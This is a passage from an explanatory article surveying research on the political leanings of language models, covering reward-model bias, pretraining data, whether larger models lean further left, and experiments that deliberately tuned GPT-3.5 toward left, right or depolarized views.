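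However, many test items are questions of value. Facts alone can't settle whether the death penalty is wrong, whether sex outside marriage is immoral or how much inequality is acceptable. Accuracy could justify a one-sided answer about the cause of global warming, but not a one-sided answer to these value questions.

The results by topic also fit the accuracy explanation poorly. The sum of the paper's general coefficient and the coefficient for each topic measures how strongly the truth-trained models favoured the left-leaning statement, in points of reward. It is 0.23 for labour unions, 0.12 for LGBTQ+ rights and 0.10 for immigration, but only 0.07 for climate change. The models favoured the right-leaning statement by 0.15 on the death penalty and by 0.03 on taxation. If accuracy were the main cause, the left lean should be among the largest on climate change and much smaller on labour unions.

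Another possible cause is the pretraining data. Pythia was trained on the Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 2.5 to 1. If scientific and encyclopaedic writing in the Pile tends to appear alongside left-leaning positions, a model trained to reward factual-sounding statements could learn to reward those positions too, whether or not they are true. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

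Economic research has established whether some policies raise or lower particular outcomes, so a model's predictions about those policies can be checked against it. A model without a lean should err about equally in both directions, so more errors on one side would suggest a lean. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) warns that a user may take a model's prediction for a summary of the research when it partly repeats an assumption absorbed in training.

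### Do larger models lean further left?

*Large Means Left* reports that models with more parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts) lean further left. The study put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from Germany's 2025 election to seven open models, in German and English. For each model, it built an imaginary parliament, giving parties seats according to how much they agreed with the model. It then averaged the seats' positions on a left-right scale, where The Left counts as −100%, the SPD as −50%, the Greens as 0, the CDU/CSU as +50% and the AfD as +100%.

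Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the largest averaged 22%. The party matches that Dormuth and colleagues found for GPT-4o would also give about 22% on the same scale. The scale follows the seating order in the Bundestag, which puts the Greens exactly in the middle, so a close match with them does not move a model's score to the left.

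Seven models is a small sample, with only two in each of the larger groups. Translating the statements moved Llama 2 7B by 6.8 points, more than the gap between the small and medium groups. Rettenberger and colleagues earlier found that larger models matched particular parties more closely, but they used many of the same models, so the two studies are not independent.

Comparisons within one model family are more informative, because the models share a developer and much of their training. Debevc and colleagues found that the share of left-leaning economic answers on the compass rose steadily with model size in both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, going from 55% to 67% in Qwen 3. In Rozado's combined ranking, each larger assistant in the Gemma 1.1, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also ranks further left than the smaller ones. Some commercial models are exceptions. For example, Claude 3 Haiku,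 the smallest of its family, ranks further left than Claude 3 Opus.

Other studies find that model size has little or no effect. Among the tuned Llama and Falcon models that Faulborn and colleagues tested, those with 13 or 40 billion parameters scored close to those with 7 billion. Peng and colleagues found that size was a poor predictor of leanings across 43 models.

The studies disagree largely because they sampled different models. The smallest model in Debevc and colleagues' study had 1 billion parameters and answered no better than chance, so any larger model that understood the statements could only look more political. Faulborn and colleagues started at 7 billion, and their Llama comparison covered less than a doubling in size. Peng and colleagues combined models from many developers, whose different training choices could easily hide an effect of size.

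Size may therefore matter mainly because larger models apply whatever lean they have more consistently. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found GPT-4 more consistent across languages than GPT-3.5, but not more neutral. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), larger Qwen and Llama models were more negative than small ones about right-wing and far-right politicians but more positive about those on the centre-right, which a simple shift to the left would not produce. This evidence does not imply that the largest current models will keep moving left as they grow. In Debevc and colleagues' figures, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only two percentage points.

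### Moving the lean on purpose

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado also made three politically tuned versions of GPT-3.5. He trained LeftWingGPT on text from publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and RightWingGPT on text from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. The training data for both also included partisan answers that GPT-3.5 had written on request. He trained the third, DepolarizingGPT, on material meant to integrate the two sides.

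Each version's scores on the orientation tests moved to where Rozado had intended. This took 7.6 million tokens of text for LeftWingGPT and 6.8 million for RightWingGPT, each less than a hundred-thousandth of the trillion or more that developers can use in pre-training. But the change did not extend to everything the models wrote. In Rozado's later study, RightWingGPT used typically Republican phrases only slightly more often than typically Democratic ones.

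Tuning can also widen the range of views a model presents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) used data from Smartvote to make an open model better at representing the positions of different Swiss politicians.

Commercial developers have shifted their models' leanings too. Meta's post-training turned Llama 3.1's partisan sentences into balanced summaries, but Tam found that an internal pattern distinguishing Republican from Democratic language remained afterwards. In earlier work, artificially strengthening that pattern had made the tuned model's text more partisan, though sometimes in the opposite direction from the one intended. A model that keeps such a pattern may stop behaving neutrally when a prompt gives it a persona or a user mentions a party.

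Grok shows that a commercial assistant can end up somewhere else, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from its training.

Rozado cautions that his results don't show that companies deliberately gave their models a left lean. The ease of changing a lean is also poor evidence of where it came from. RightWingGPT began as GPT-3.5, which leaned left on nearly every test. Further training on fewer than seven million tokens overrode that lean, which could have come from web pages, raters or both.
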